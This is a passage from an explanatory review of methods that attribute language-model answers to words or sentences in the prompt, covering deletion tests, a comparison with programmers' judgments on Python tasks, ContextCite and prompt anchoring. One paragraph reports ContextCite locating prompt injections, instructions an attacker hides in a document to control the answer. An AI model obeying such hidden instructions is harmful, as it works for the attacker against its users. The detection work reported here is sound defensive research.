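| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 |

The simplest methods clearly beat a random order on the fine-tuned model. On the off-the-shelf version, their advantage shrank to about four points, and no method consistently beat chance on news articles. This is discouraging because nearly everyone who uses a chat assistant uses a general model. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because the researchers used only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommended at least 20.

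The off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models also responded differently to damaged text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called an altered review unnatural if the model found it less probable than 99 per cent of the original reviews. For the off-the-shelf model, replacing tokens with a mask symbol made more than 90 per cent of the reviews unnatural in the main comparison. Deleting the tokens made 20 to 81 per cent unnatural, depending on which method had chosen them, and 1 to 11 per cent of the editors' versions were unnatural. For the fine-tuned model, less than 3 per cent of the reviews were unnatural after any of the alterations. Fine-tuning may make a model more robust to damage, but it may also make its probabilities less useful for distinguishing natural text from unnatural.

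These findings suggest caution with methods like gSMILE that delete words from prompts to general models. There is good reason to delete whole sentences instead, since this usually leaves grammatical text, but it can still change what a pronoun refers to. The test covered only classification. Extending it to free text would require the editor to aim for a different answer, and there may be thousands of possible answers.

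### Comparing models with programmers

An early attempt to diagnose generated text compared the words models relied on with the words people considered important. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,138 short Python programming tasks. Two experienced programmers marked the words essential to each task, on average 7 out of about 30. A third programmer checked a sample and largely agreed.

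The researchers then scored the same words for six models, using up to twelve methods. Six methods relied on attention weights, four on gradients and two on changes to the prompt. The researchers could use only the last two on GPT-4, because its weights are secret. Agreement with the programmers was low. The method that matched their choices best overall replaced each word with a guess from BERT and measured how much the program changed. Its agreement with the programmers never exceeded 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

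Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs by hand and judged that the scores could explain 57 of them, or 27 per cent. The explanations fell into five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | What the program did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s | Required at least one "b" | 6 |
| Neglected description | Raise the individual elements of a list to a power | Raised only one element | 13 |
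| Neglected operation | Count the matching pairs in two lists | Checked whether the two lists were equal | 6 |
| Neglected data type | Match a word with a "z" in it, but not at either end | Never looked for a "z" | 7 |
| Wrong meaning | Find the nth Bell number, the number of ways to divide n items into groups | Calculated a factorial | 25 |

Scoring helped least in the largest group, 25 cases in which the important word, such as "bell", had a high score but the model still connected it to the wrong code. As with the film reviews, people had to work out the sense themselves. The scores identified neglected words in only 32 of the 211 errors, about 15 per cent.

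Even that figure may be too high. The analysis covered only incorrect programs. Agreement with the programmers was low in general, so the models probably "neglected" important words when writing many correct programs too. The results also varied between models. The patterns explained 54 of 172 errors by CodeGen-2.7B, a small open-weight model, but only 3 of 39 by GPT-4.

In a separate study, 22 students with programming experience looked at tasks, CodeGen's programs and the words that three methods had highlighted. They rated how well each method's highlights matched their own attention on a scale from 1 to 7. SHAP, which works by changing the prompt, scored 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. The students also considered SHAP the best at explaining why a program was right or wrong. Across the full set of tasks, though, SHAP's top ten words matched the programmers' markings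 less closely than the gradient method's did. The students' preference is evidence that SHAP's highlights seem plausible to people, but not that they faithfully reflect how the model works. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still did not trust the model.

### Should a model weigh words as people do?

The comparison with programmers assumes that a good model should rely on the words people consider important. Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. Kou and colleagues cite work in which training the classifiers to focus where people do raised performance by up to 23 per cent. People may also find it easier to trust a model that focuses on the same things they do.

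Their own data suggest the opposite. CodeParrot, the weakest of the six models, solved 3.6 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-4, the best, solved 67 per cent. On the five words that the BERT method scored highest, agreement with the programmers was 0.29 for CodeParrot and 0.04 for GPT-4, the lowest of the six. With SHAP, GPT-4 agreed with the programmers about as much as CodeParrot and the other models did.

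A low score can even be a sign that the model understood the task well, because a capable model may infer a missing word from the rest of the task and write the same program without it. The wording of programming tasks also tends to be predictable, so BERT sometimes replaces a word with the same word. The prompt then stays the same, and the word scores zero however much the model depends on it.

It is safer to use the model's answers to judge whether it misread a task. Programmers may disagree about how much weight the phrase "zero or more" deserves, but they will agree that changing it to "one or more" requires a different program. If the model writes the same program for both, it has misread at least one of the tasks. People still have to supply the correct answers, but they no longer have to assume that the model should reach them the way a person would.

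### Using a diagnosis

ContextCite has led to a simple way to improve answers drawn from long contexts. The model answers once, ContextCite finds the sentences the answer relied on, and the model answers again with only those sentences. This improved Llama-3-8B's answers on two sets of 1,000 questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had sometimes found the right sentences but misinterpreted them because of the irrelevant text around them. Removing the rest of the text won't help if the first answer relied on the wrong sentences.

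The scores can also flag answers that need checking. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its answer was correct when it was given only the top-scoring sentences than when it was given the whole context. Another test used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the answer. The hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. However, some of the test sets contained only about 20 attacks, and the method sometimes missed an instruction that changed the answer only slightly.

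Another repair, selective prompt anchoring, strengthens chosen words instead of removing the rest. Yuan Tian and Tianyi Zhang developed it for models that write code. At each step, the method calculates the model's logits with and without the chosen words, then adds a multiple of the difference to the logits with them. In the toy request "do not delete the files today", the word "not" lowers the faulty model's score from 0.9 to 0.8. Adding that difference of −0.1 seven more times lowers the score to 0.1, which is the undue influence of "today". Tian and Zhang reported that more of the generated programs passed their tests with anchoring than without it. Investigators can also use anchoring to strengthen a word when they want to confirm that a model underweights it. But the method needs the model's logits, and too much strengthening would make the model overweight the chosen words.

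Any such repair depends on how much text each score covers. A score for the whole sentence "You are not allowed to use any commas" can't show whether the model missed "not" or "commas", but scores for single words are less reliable. CafGa, an interactive tool from 2025, lets users group the words themselves before it calculates the scores. Participants in its user study found these explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods. Like the students' ratings of SHAP, this mainly shows that people could understand the explanations. A practical compromise is to search by sentence first, then reword phrases within the few sentences that score highly.

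### The leading closed models

The closed models in these studies are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude 2.1, all far behind the leading closed models of late 2026. The strongest evidence is for ContextCite, and it comes from open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to the leading closed models. GPT-4's errors were much harder to explain than CodeGen's, and stronger models may be better at filling in whatever an investigator removes.

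Providers of reasoning models may hide some or all of the chain of thought, a difficulty that none of the query-only methods was designed for. An investigator can't hold hidden text fixed, so every altered prompt produces new reasoning as well as a new answer. When an investigator removes a sentence, the answer may therefore change by chance and not because of the removal. If removing a sentence lowers the rate of a particular error from 60 to 40 per cent, an investigator would need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is practical for one suspected sentence, but testing hundreds would take tens of thousands of runs.

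It is also unclear how well the methods work on long prompts. The ContextCite tests used datasets that averaged between 32 and 166 sentences per context. An agent's prompt can be much longer and may repeat the same instruction or file many times, and linear scores are most likely to understate a sentence's importance when there is such repetition. Researchers could test this by taking prompts that a current model answers correctly, adding one sentence that reliably causes an error, and repeating the surrounding material to different degrees. They could then count how often each method finds the added sentence, and how many runs it needs compared with removing half of the prompt at a time.
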